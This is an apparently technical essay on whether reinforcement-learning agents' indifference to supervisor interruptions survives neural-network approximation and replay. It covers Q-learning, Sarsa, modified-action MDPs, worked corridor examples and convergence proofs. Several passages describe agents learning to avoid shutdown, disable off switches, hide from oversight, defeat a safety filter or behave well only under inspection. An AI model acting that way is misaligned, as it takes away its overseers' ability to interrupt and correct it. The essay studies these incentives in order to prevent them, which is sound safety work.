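# Whether tabular guarantees of indifference to interruptions survive function approximation and experience replay

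## What does it mean for a learning agent to ignore interruptions?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward from its surroundings, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. People who supervise such an agent often keep some way to override it, such as a stop button. Here, an interruption is a supervisor's override that replaces the agent's action with another for one or more steps. An agent is indifferent to interruptions if it ends up with the values and behaviour it would have learned without them. Some simple learning algorithms provably have this property, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to the neural-network systems that people now train.

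*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in matters more, so the owner gives it a larger reward. But because of rain, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors on half of its trips outside, and those trips earn nothing. An algorithm that simply averages over these outcomes will undervalue going outside, which gives the robot an incentive to stay in and sort. The owner's reward function is correct, but the interruptions distort what the robot learns from it.

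Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the rainy trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. If supervisors mostly step in when a trip is going badly, the remaining trips make going outside look better than it is. They propose instead that the button temporarily change the agent's behaviour and leave its observations alone. For the learning algorithm, an interruption is then equivalent to the agent taking some other action. Learning algorithms must already handle odd actions, because agents explore.

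### Why neither avoidance nor seeking

The more familiar worry is that an agent will learn to avoid interruptions. If it loses reward whenever someone presses the stop button, it has a reason to disable the button or to work where nobody can see it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites a case from earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues, in which a learned filter blocked bad actions and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated it.

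An agent can also learn to seek interruptions, which is easier to overlook than learning to avoid them. Suppose the safety driver of a half-trained self-driving car grabs the wheel near the edge of the road and then steers well. If the learning algorithm credits the car with the good driving that follows, the car can learn to drift towards the edge. Langlois and Everitt make the related point that a policy should not come to rely on supervisors who override the agent in training but not in deployment.

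The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, wrote in its summary of the 2016 paper that even an agent with a long history of interruptions should act as though it will never be interrupted again. It should neither prevent its operators from interrupting it nor force them to do so. MIRI treats this as one part of corrigibility, its word for an agent's disposition to assist the people who correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

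One branch of robot learning uses interventions to train robots to avoid further interventions, rather than to be indifferent to them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its simulation, a supervisor steps in when a lander descends too fast near the ground. A method that optimises only for avoiding the supervisor learns to stay away from the ground, and so never lands. Such methods did well when the interventions carried enough information to determine the right behaviour, and degraded as the interventions became less informative. The lander's problem is a purer form of the warehouse robot's, except that the warehouse robot's designers did not ask for avoidance.

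Indifference also has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt observe that an algorithm that ignores overrides will also ignore damage the agent does to itself, if that damage makes the action that happens differ from the one the agent chose. Orseau and Armstrong concede that indifference is the wrong aim for scheduled interruptions. For example, operators who switch a robot off at two every night would want it to put down what it is carrying just before then.

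Indifference to interruptions also concerns only what the agent learns, not how well it copes when it gets control back. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone whose neural network carries a memory from step to step. During an override, that memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres the network did not choose, and the risk of collision rose after the handover. A perfectly indifferent drone could still have this problem. Their best redesign of the network cut collisions after the handover by 74% relative to the ordinary recurrent network.

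### Values, policies and two update rules

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The probabilities of $r$ and $s'$ depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

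A Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there. "Carrying on" is where the ambiguity lies, since somebody has to say how the agent behaves afterwards. If it behaves as well as possible, the true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

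Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure. The simplest version keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the entry for the pair just tried some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a number called the update target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Sarsa, an older relative of many current methods, differs in one term. Where Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions, Sarsa waits to see which action $a_{\text{next}}$ actually follows and uses the value of that one:

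$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\,\right]$$

The name Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action. In both cases, the agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks a random one so that it keeps exploring.

Sarsa learns on-policy, so it estimates the value of the behaviour that produces its data, including mistakes and random steps. Q-learning learns off-policy, so it estimates the value of always taking the best action, using data from a different policy.

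When a supervisor can interrupt the agent, the action its policy chooses (the intended action) may differ from the action that takes effect (the executed action). Langlois and Everitt model this by extending the Markov decision process with a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that maps the agent's policy and the current state to a distribution over executed actions. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). It covers interruptions and anything else that can change an action after the agent chooses it, such as a worn-out motor.

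When a supervisor overrides the agent's next action, Sarsa uses the supervisor's action as $a_{\text{next}}$, so any loss in expected return from the override lowers the estimated value of the action that led to it. Q-learning's update differs only in using the maximum over next actions, which does not depend on what the supervisor did.

An agent's indifference to interruptions depends on whose next action goes into the update target. An earlier experimental paper by Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that off-policy learning produces this indifference, but Langlois and Everitt show that the off-policy label is a poor guide. In one version of Sarsa, the update uses a virtual next action, drawn afresh from the agent's own policy regardless of the action actually taken. They still class this algorithm as on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

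### What a deep Q-network adds

A table is hopeless for a video game, where almost every screen is new. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore computed Q-values with a neural network, which took the last four frames of the game as input and gave one Q-value per available action as output. They called it a deep Q-network. This is function approximation: all the Q-values come from one shared set of parameters $\theta$, so a training step that adjusts one of them generally shifts others too. The agent also kept a replay buffer, a store of its most recent million frames of experience, and trained on batches of 32 transitions drawn at random from it. Consecutive frames resemble each other closely, and random draws break up the resemblance. The same authors note that replay requires off-policy learning, because the parameters have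 changed since the agent gathered the data, and they give this as their motive for choosing Q-learning. The 2015 version, which played 49 games where the original had played seven, added a target network. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this is a frozen copy of the parameters, written $\theta^-$, which the algorithm refreshes only periodically, so that the update target does not shift with every training step. Put together, the network learns by shrinking the squared error

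$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

on transitions from the buffer. The maximum over next actions is still there, which is a reason for hope. Nearly everything around it has changed.

### The corridor task

In a small numerical example, an agent at a start position chooses between a detour and a two-cell corridor. The discount factor is 0.9.

- At the start, Detour pays 0.7 and ends the episode. Enter pays 0 and leads to cell 1.
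- In cell 1, Forward pays 0 and leads to cell 2.
- In cell 2, Forward pays 1 and ends the episode.
- In either cell, Stop pays 0 and ends the episode.
- In cell 2, with probability $p$, a supervisor replaces the agent's action with Stop.

The learning algorithm receives the action that took effect, so an overridden step in cell 2 is recorded as Stop, with reward 0. If it were recorded as Forward, the entry for Forward in cell 2 would average $1-p$, and the interruptions would affect even Q-learning's estimates. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can record the action before modification when the agent should take the modification into account.

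The six state-action pairs fit in a table with six entries. In cell 2, Forward is worth 1 and Stop is worth 0 under both Q-learning and Sarsa, because each entry describes what follows when that action is actually carried out.

The two algorithms differ in the update one step earlier. Suppose the agent moves Forward from cell 1, arrives in cell 2 and intends to go Forward again, but the supervisor substitutes Stop. Q-learning updates the value of Forward in cell 1 towards $0 + 0.9 \times \max(1, 0) = 0.9$, while Sarsa updates it towards $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$. On visits without an override, both use 0.9. Q-learning's entry therefore settles at 0.9, while Sarsa's settles at the average of its targets, $0.9(1-p)$, as exploration decays to zero.

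One step earlier, Enter is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ if the algorithm ignores interruptions. That is more than the detour's 0.7, so the agent enters at every $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$ the agent never observes what Forward does in cell 2, so the table has nothing to learn from. If the algorithm counts interruptions, Enter is worth $0.81(1-p)$, which falls below 0.7 once $p$ exceeds $1 - 0.7/0.81 \approx 0.136$.

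| Probability of interruption $p$ | Enter, interruptions ignored | Enter, interruptions counted | Choice if counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Enter |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | Enter |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.648 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.081 | Detour |

The column of counted values also gives the average return, discounted to the start, that an agent actually earns by entering the corridor. At $p = 0.5$, the indifferent agent enters and earns an average of 0.405, when the detour would have given it 0.7, and it does the same in the next episode. This is a mistake by the ordinary standard of reinforcement learning, but it is what the designer asked for. The supervisor can interrupt as often as seems necessary without teaching the agent to avoid the corridor, and when the supervisor leaves, the agent already has the right policy for a corridor without interruptions.

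In this task, we can see an agent avoid interruptions but not seek them, because Stop is never better than what the agent would have done in cell 2. To see an agent seek interruptions, we would need a supervisor who acts better than the agent, like the safety driver above.

The convergence theorems guarantee that Q-learning's value for Enter converges to 0.81 if the values are stored in a table and every action is tried in every state infinitely often. The value may not come out at 0.81 in other settings. A neural network might compute the six values from shared parameters and learn from old transitions in a buffer, using targets from a delayed copy of itself. The agent might rarely get to go Forward in cell 2, or it might plan with a learned model of the corridor in which some visits to cell 2 just end.

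A network trained with no supervisor might estimate the value of Enter at 0.78 or 0.84 through ordinary approximation error, so an inaccurate estimate alone does not show that interruptions affected what the agent learned. The test is whether the estimate changes when only $p$ changes, and whether it changes enough to alter the agent's choice. The margin between Enter and Detour is 0.11. If the estimate for Enter falls by more than that as interruptions become more frequent, the agent has learned to take the detour because of the supervisor, even if the theorem guarantees indifference in the tabular case.

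## What exactly do the tabular theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Orseau and Armstrong proved the original tabular guarantee in 2016, for a supervisor whose overrides depend on the agent's situation. Langlois and Everitt extended it in 2021 to supervisors who can also react to the agent's policy. Both versions rest on the same argument about how a table of Q-values converges, so the question for both is which steps of that argument need a table.

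### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three ingredients. The initiation function $I$ takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high when the situation calls for an interruption, for example when a robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a stop signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ is what the agent does in that case, such as stepping back. The bound $\theta_t$ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. An agent with its own policy $\pi$, called the base policy, then acts according to

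$$INT^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history.

$\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the stop button, so it belongs to the agent and not to the environment. It doesn't measure how often a human presses the button. If the button always worked in some situation, the agent might never find out what its own action does there, which is what happens in the corridor task at $p = 1$. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start $\theta_t$ below 1 and require it to rise to 1 in the limit.

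Their definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures. Take the history that the agent has produced by time $t$, interruptions included, and suppose that nobody ever interrupts it again. The base policy would collect some return from there, and the best possible policy $\pi^*$ would collect at least as much. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which the gap disappears:

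$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V_t^{INT^\theta(\pi),\,\pi^*} - V_t^{INT^\theta(\pi),\,\pi}\Big] = 0$$

The left superscript is the policy that produced the history, and the right one is the policy that takes over. A weaker version requires only that the average of the gap over time go to zero, which allows for agents that never stop exploring.

"Every interruption policy" is a strong requirement, since it includes foolish or malicious supervisors. But the definition only concerns the limit, so an agent could avoid its supervisor for the first million steps and still satisfy it.

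An agent that maximises its return with the interruptions taken into account does not satisfy it. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $b$ pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $a$ pays 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ pays 1 again, but an interruption there forces action $b$, which pays 0. Without interruptions, always taking $a$ returns $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and staying in $s_1$ with $b$ returns $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$, so $a$ is better. With interruptions, the second reward arrives only with probability $1-\theta$. Even if every later step went perfectly, the return from always choosing $a$ would be at most

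$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 2 - 0.5\,\theta$$

Once $\theta$ reaches 0.5, this is at most 1.75, and the true figure is lower because the supervisor can interrupt again later. The return-maximising agent therefore stays in $s_1$, where it collects 1.8 and is never interrupted again. If the supervisor stopped interrupting, this policy would keep earning 1.8 even though 2 was available. The state $s_1$ corresponds to the detour in the corridor task.

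For the learning algorithms, Orseau and Armstrong make the usual convergence assumptions: finitely many states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that decay at a suitable speed. They also require that exploration fade out and that the agent, interruptions and all, still try every action in every state infinitely often. Under these conditions Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Its values converge to the solution of

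$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{INT}} Q(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

and the term with $\pi^{INT}$ in it carries the supervisor's behaviour into the agent's values.

The repaired version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, uses a virtual next action drawn from the base policy instead of from $INT^\theta(\pi)$. As exploration fades, that action becomes the one with the highest Q-value, so Safe Sarsa matches Q-learning in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak property for an idealised, uncomputable agent that plans over all deterministic computable environments.

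### Four objectives that used to be one

In Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process, the rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ for which action is executed can depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states far from its current one. They give the example of a supervisor who inspects the hidden activations of a policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, in which interruptions depend on the current state, is the special case $P_A = \theta I\,\pi^{INT} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$.

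In an ordinary Markov decision process, a designer can get an optimal policy by asking for the policy with the highest return, the solution of the Bellman optimality equation, or a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values. With action modification, these requests are no longer equivalent, and the last can be interpreted in two ways, so there are four objectives.

Reward maximisation asks for the policy that earns the most in practice, with $P_A$ operating:

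$$\pi^{RM} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies and other black-box searches work this way. They try out a policy, add up the reward and keep whatever did well.

Bellman optimality requires $Q^*$, the solution of the Bellman equation behind Q-learning, which takes a maximum over next actions. Because $P_A$ does not appear in that equation, $Q^*$ is the optimal value function of the task without modifications. Langlois and Everitt prove this in one sentence but count it among the paper's more significant results.

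The remaining two objectives both ask for a policy $\pi$ that always takes the action with the highest value, where the values assume that the agent carries on with $\pi$. They differ in what "carries on" means. The virtual policy value uses the intended next action, and the empirical policy value uses the executed one:

$$Q^{VPV}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')} Q^{VPV}(s',a')$$

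$$Q^{EPV}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')} Q^{EPV}(s',a')$$

The virtual objective has the same solution as Bellman optimality, so it also ignores $P_A$. The other two objectives respond to $P_A$ in different ways. Langlois and Everitt say a learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards states where the modification is less constraining, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid the modification in the current step, either by choosing an action that does not trigger it or by making the policy look acceptable to whoever inspects it.

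Causal diagrams make this precise. A learner can have an incentive to respond to $P_A$ only if $P_A$ affects some reward by two routes, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. The incentive concerns the policy itself if the routes meet before the policy has influenced any state, and concerns the state if they meet at a state or later.

A small change to the corridor task separates the two incentives. Suppose cell 2 offers another action, Creep, which gives a reward of 0.9, ends the episode and is never interrupted by the supervisor. If the agent chooses Forward there, the supervisor replaces it with Stop with probability 0.5, as before.

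| Objective | Choice at the start | Choice in cell 2 | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Enter | Forward | 0.405 |
| Virtual policy value | Enter | Forward | 0.405 |
| Empirical policy value | Detour | Forward, if it ever got there | 0.7 |
| Reward maximisation | Enter | Creep | 0.729 |

Under the empirical objective, the agent avoids the corridor because the objective accounts for the override ahead. But once in cell 2, the agent would still choose Forward, because Forward's own entry is 1 and Creep's is 0.9. The empirical objective therefore creates the state incentive but not the policy incentive, while reward maximisation creates both. Here the policy incentive leads the agent to choose Creep, which may be what the supervisor wanted. The same incentive can also favour a policy that cooperates only under inspection, as it did in Langlois and Everitt's oversight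 experiment.

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how interruptions affect what it learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used that distinction to explain why Q-learning is safely interruptible while unmodified Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are not. But Virtual Sarsa (Langlois and Everitt's name for an algorithm with Safe Sarsa's update), ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, and they pursue three different objectives. Off-policy learning can also produce values that include a supervisor's overrides. For example, an engineer could use one robot's logs to estimate how well another robot would do with its supervisor in place.

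The four objectives do not cover every algorithm. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and they left its exact behaviour to future work.

### When the empirical objective has no solution

The empirical objective is circular because the policy depends on the values, the values depend on the overrides, and the overrides can depend on the policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no policy satisfies the objective, using a discount factor of 0.9. In the starting state, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the agent's policy. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The supervisor intervenes only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, and then substitutes action 2.

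Suppose the policy chooses action 3 with some probability $\alpha$ below 1, and action 1 otherwise. Nobody interferes, and solving the equation gives action 3 the value

$$Q(3) = \frac{1 + 1.8\,(1-\alpha)}{1 - 0.9\,\alpha}$$

This is 2.8 at $\alpha = 0$ and rises towards 10, so action 3 is always better than action 1 and a greedy policy should choose it with certainty. But when the policy does that, the supervisor steps in, the value of action 3 drops to $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$, and action 1 is best again. So no policy is greedy with respect to its own action values.

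Orseau and Armstrong's equation for Sarsa always has exactly one solution when interruptions depend only on the state and $\theta$ is held fixed. It can fail to have exactly one only if the supervisor reacts to the policy. The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution under any supervisor.

### How the convergence proof works

Langlois and Everitt's Theorem 5 covers Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa at once. After each step the algorithm applies

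$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = \big(1-\alpha_t(s,a)\big)Q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t(s,a)\big[R + \gamma\, Q_t(S',A')\big]$$

where $S'$ is the next state and $A'$ comes from some rule $\Lambda_t(S', Q_t)$. For Q-learning the rule picks the action with the highest value. For Virtual Sarsa it draws from the agent's own policy, and for ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, it draws from $P_A$. The theorem has three conditions. The rule must settle down to a limit $\Lambda$. The learning rates must add up to infinity for every entry while their squares add up to something finite. And there must be a table $Q^\Lambda$ that solves the Bellman equation for $\Lambda$. The conclusion is that $Q^\Lambda$ is the only such table and that $Q_t$ converges to it with probability 1.

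The proof follows the error $\Delta_t = Q_t - Q^\Lambda$. Subtracting $Q^\Lambda$ from both sides of the update gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}(s,a) = \big(1-\alpha_t(s,a)\big)\Delta_t(s,a) + \alpha_t(s,a)\,F_t(s,a)$$

with $F_t(s,a) = R + \gamma Q_t(S',A') - Q^\Lambda(s,a)$. So each update replaces a fraction of the old error with a fresh quantity $F_t$, and the question is whether $F_t$ tends to be smaller than the error it replaces.

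Indifference relies on each entry having its own learning rate, which is zero unless that entry's state-action pair has just occurred. When a supervisor replaces Forward with Stop in cell 2, the entry for Stop is updated and the entry for Forward does not change. For a given state and executed action, the reward and next state follow the same distribution regardless of who chose the action. In Q-learning, the supervisor can therefore influence which entries are updated and when, but not the values they converge to.

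Next comes the contraction. For Q-learning, the average of $F_t$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F_t(s,a)]\big| = \gamma\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q_t(S',a') - \max_{a'}Q^*(S',a')\big]\Big| \le \gamma\,\max_{s',a'}\big|Q_t(s',a') - Q^*(s',a')\big|$$

because the largest numbers in two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. The right-hand side is $\gamma$ times the worst error anywhere in the table, known as the error in the maximum norm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, enough updates bring every entry to within about 90% of the old worst error, then 81%, and so on down to zero. The maximum norm gives a rare pair and a common one the same weight, which is why the argument can do without any information about how often each occurs.

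The remainder is noise from two sources. The first is random rewards and transitions. The learning rates have an infinite sum, which lets an entry change by as much as necessary, and a finite sum of squares, which keeps the accumulated randomness under control. The second source is the difference between $\Lambda_t$ and $\Lambda$, which arises, for instance, when Virtual Sarsa's virtual next action is exploratory. This difference adds a term that goes to zero as exploration fades. A lemma that Satinder Singh and colleagues used for ordinary Sarsa in 2000 then gives $\Delta_t \to 0$.

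The theorem as stated is too general, though. Langlois and Everitt allow $\Lambda$ to be an arbitrary function of the table, but the contraction step in their proof evaluates $Q_t$ and $Q^\Lambda$ at the same next action, and $\Lambda$ may pick different actions for different tables. The inequality above covers the case where $\Lambda$ takes the maximum, but the step can fail if $\Lambda$ reacts to the policy in some other way. The corridor task provides a counterexample. Suppose the supervisor never interferes while the agent's policy at the start favours Enter, but overrides the agent 90% of the time in cell 2 while the policy favours Detour. An agent that enters finds Enter worth 0.81 and keeps entering. An agent that takes the detour learns from occasional exploratory visits that Enter is worth 0.081, and keeps taking the detour. Both tables solve the empirical equations, so the solution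 is not unique, and the result of Empirical Sarsa can depend on its starting point.

This limits what the theorem establishes about Empirical Sarsa. It does not affect the results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which are the ones that matter for indifference.

### Visit frequency changes the speed and not the limit

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of training steps on which a pair occurs. With a small learning rate $\alpha$, the entry for that pair moves on average by

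$$\alpha\, d(s,a)\,\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a'}Q(S',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

per step. The entry comes to rest where the bracket is zero, and the position of that point does not depend on $d(s,a)$ as long as $d(s,a)$ is positive. A supervisor who halves $d(s,a)$ halves the speed.

In the corridor task, Forward in cell 2 has a true value of 1. If its table entry starts at 0 and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the entry needs 44 updates to come within 0.01 of that value. An agent that always intends Forward needs 44 visits to make those updates without interruptions. If it is interrupted with probability $p$, it needs an average of 88 visits at $p = 0.5$, 440 at $p = 0.9$ and 4,400 at $p = 0.99$.

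Recent theory shows how far the rarest pair governs the whole table. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, considers tabular Q-learning from a single stream of experience under a fixed behaviour policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices to bring every entry within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ is

$$\frac{H^4}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} + \mathfrak{h}_\star$$

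Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the rarest pair, and $\mathfrak{h}_\star$ measures how long the time-reversed process takes to get from one pair to another. The supervisor's habits affect $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mathfrak{h}_\star$ but not $Q^*$. If Forward in cell 2 is the rarest pair, and visits to the cell stay equally common, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 50. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the least-visited pair as an information bottleneck for the same reason. If the behaviour policy rules out some action, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and such bounds become vacuous, as *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out.

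The claim that interruptions change the speed of learning but not its limit also relies on there being only one limit. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study several agents learning together, where there may be more than one stable outcome, so they define safe interruptibility without mentioning optimal policies. Their definition requires that every state-action pair still occur infinitely often and that the distribution of the next table, given the current tables, the state and the action, not depend on $\theta$. Q-learning on the joint actions of all agents meets this definition. Even so, they note that interruptions cause some entries to receive more updates than others, which can affect which stable outcome the agents reach. A single tabular agent doesn't have this problem because the contraction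 has only one fixed point.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Some of the assumptions do more work than they appear to. Decaying learning rates look like a technicality, and people often use a constant rate in practice because it is simpler and faster. Langlois and Everitt themselves switched to a fixed rate of 0.1 in one gridworld, where the decaying rate was extremely slow. But Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, prove that at a small constant rate $\alpha$ the table does not converge to a point. It keeps fluctuating around an average of

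$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\infty] = Q^* + \alpha B + \text{smaller terms}$$

provided that each state has a single best action. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) likewise describes the end state of constant-rate Q-learning by a distribution. The vector $B$ depends on the task and on the behaviour policy, and interruptions change the behaviour policy. So even a table can retain a slight trace of the supervisor. The trace is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, and Zhang and Xie can cancel its leading term by running the algorithm at rates $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$ and combining the two averages. It is absent from the corridor task, where rewards and transitions are deterministic and every entry settles exactly.

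The guarantee also depends on the learner receiving the executed action, as the corridor task has already shown. When it receives the intended action instead, any random replacement of that action becomes part of the environment. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this out for noise that turns action $a$ into $\tilde a$ with probability $\rho(\tilde a \mid a)$. For a finite set of actions, the learner faces the new transition probabilities

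$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)\,\rho(\tilde a \mid a)$$

Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of the altered task, with the interruptions built in.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that interruptions depend only on the current state, but remark that dependence on the past would be harmless for most of their results, since it affects the agent's behaviour and not the environment. That holds as long as the agent observes the full state. Suppose that on half of all visits an obstacle the agent cannot see blocks cell 2, so that Forward yields 0, and that the supervisor can see the obstacle and overrides the agent exactly when it is there. Without the supervisor, the table entry for Forward averages 0.5, Enter is worth 0.405, and the agent takes the detour. With the supervisor, the agent carries out Forward only when the way is clear, so the entry converges to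 1 and Enter is worth 0.81. Q-learning has then learned to rely on being overridden, even with a perfect table. Conrad and colleagues extend the modified-action model to such cases by letting $P_A$ depend on the whole interaction history, but the convergence theorem does not follow from this broader definition.

Other learning agents cause a similar problem. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, a passenger named Adam sometimes takes over his self-driving car to brake, but not when the car behind, carrying Bob, is too close. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because then Adam never brakes and both cars go faster. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but its learning algorithm treats Adam's interventions as part of the environment.

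| Assumption | What it does in the proof | What breaks it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A finite table with one entry per pair | An update to one entry leaves the others alone | A neural network, which computes all Q-values from shared parameters |
| Infinitely many executed visits to every pair | Every error keeps shrinking | Limited exploration, overrides that always succeed, or a replay buffer with no uninterrupted examples |
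| Decaying learning rates | Noise averages out completely | The constant learning rates common in practice |
| The learner observes the executed action | Reward and next state do not depend on who chose the action | Logs of intended actions, or a world model trained on them |
| A one-step target with the agent's own next action | Later overrides stay out of the target | Multi-step returns, which add up rewards from executed actions |
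| Interruptions depend only on the observed state and the policy | An override reveals nothing hidden about the outcome | Supervisors who see more than the agent does |

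## Do learned values still ignore interruptions when states share parameters?

In a table, interruptions affect only the speed of learning, because each state-action pair has its own stored value. When pairs share parameters, reducing the error on one pair can increase the error on another, and pairs that appear more often in the data carry more weight in training. Interruptions change how often pairs appear, so they can change the values the network learns even when the update target depends only on the agent's own next action.

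### A compromise weighted by visits

The effect already appears in linear function approximation, which is much simpler than a neural network. The designer describes each pair by a list of numbers $x(s,a)$, its features, and the learner computes $Q(s,a) = x(s,a)^\top w$ from a single list of weights $w$. After each step, linear Q-learning applies

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]\,x(s,a)$$

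The bracketed term is the same error used in the tabular update, but correcting it for one state-action pair now also changes the value of every other pair with overlapping features.

Write $\delta(s,a)$ for the average of that bracket at a given pair. The shares $d(s,a)$ of training steps, taken over all pairs, make up the visitation distribution. Learning comes to rest when

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)\,x(s,a) = 0$$

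In a table, each state-action pair has its own feature, so the sum splits into one equation per pair and $d(s,a)$ drops out of each. When pairs share features, the sum doesn't split, so a positive error at one pair can cancel a negative error at another, and $d$ determines how large one must be to cancel the other.

The usual name for this condition is the projected Bellman equation. In the notation of *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026), with $w$ for the weights, it reads

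$$\Phi w = \Pi_D\big(R + \gamma P V_w\big), \qquad \Pi_D = \Phi\,(\Phi^\top D\,\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top D$$

$\Phi$ stacks the features of all pairs, $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the visitation distribution, $R$ holds the rewards, $P$ the transition probabilities, and $V_w$ the value of the best action in each state. The expression in parentheses is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Usually no choice of weights can produce these Q-values exactly, so $\Pi_D$ replaces them with the closest ones that some choice of weights can produce, as measured by squared error with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) expresses the same condition as a least-squares fit, in which weights are a solution if computing targets from them, holding those targets fixed, and fitting new weights to them returns the same weights.

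The expression in parentheses still does not contain Langlois and Everitt's modification rule $P_A$. But $D$ is based on executed actions, so it depends on $P_A$, and the supervisor therefore affects the learned values through the projection. For a table, $\Phi$ is the identity matrix, so $D$ cancels and $\Pi_D$ is also the identity.

### One number for both cells

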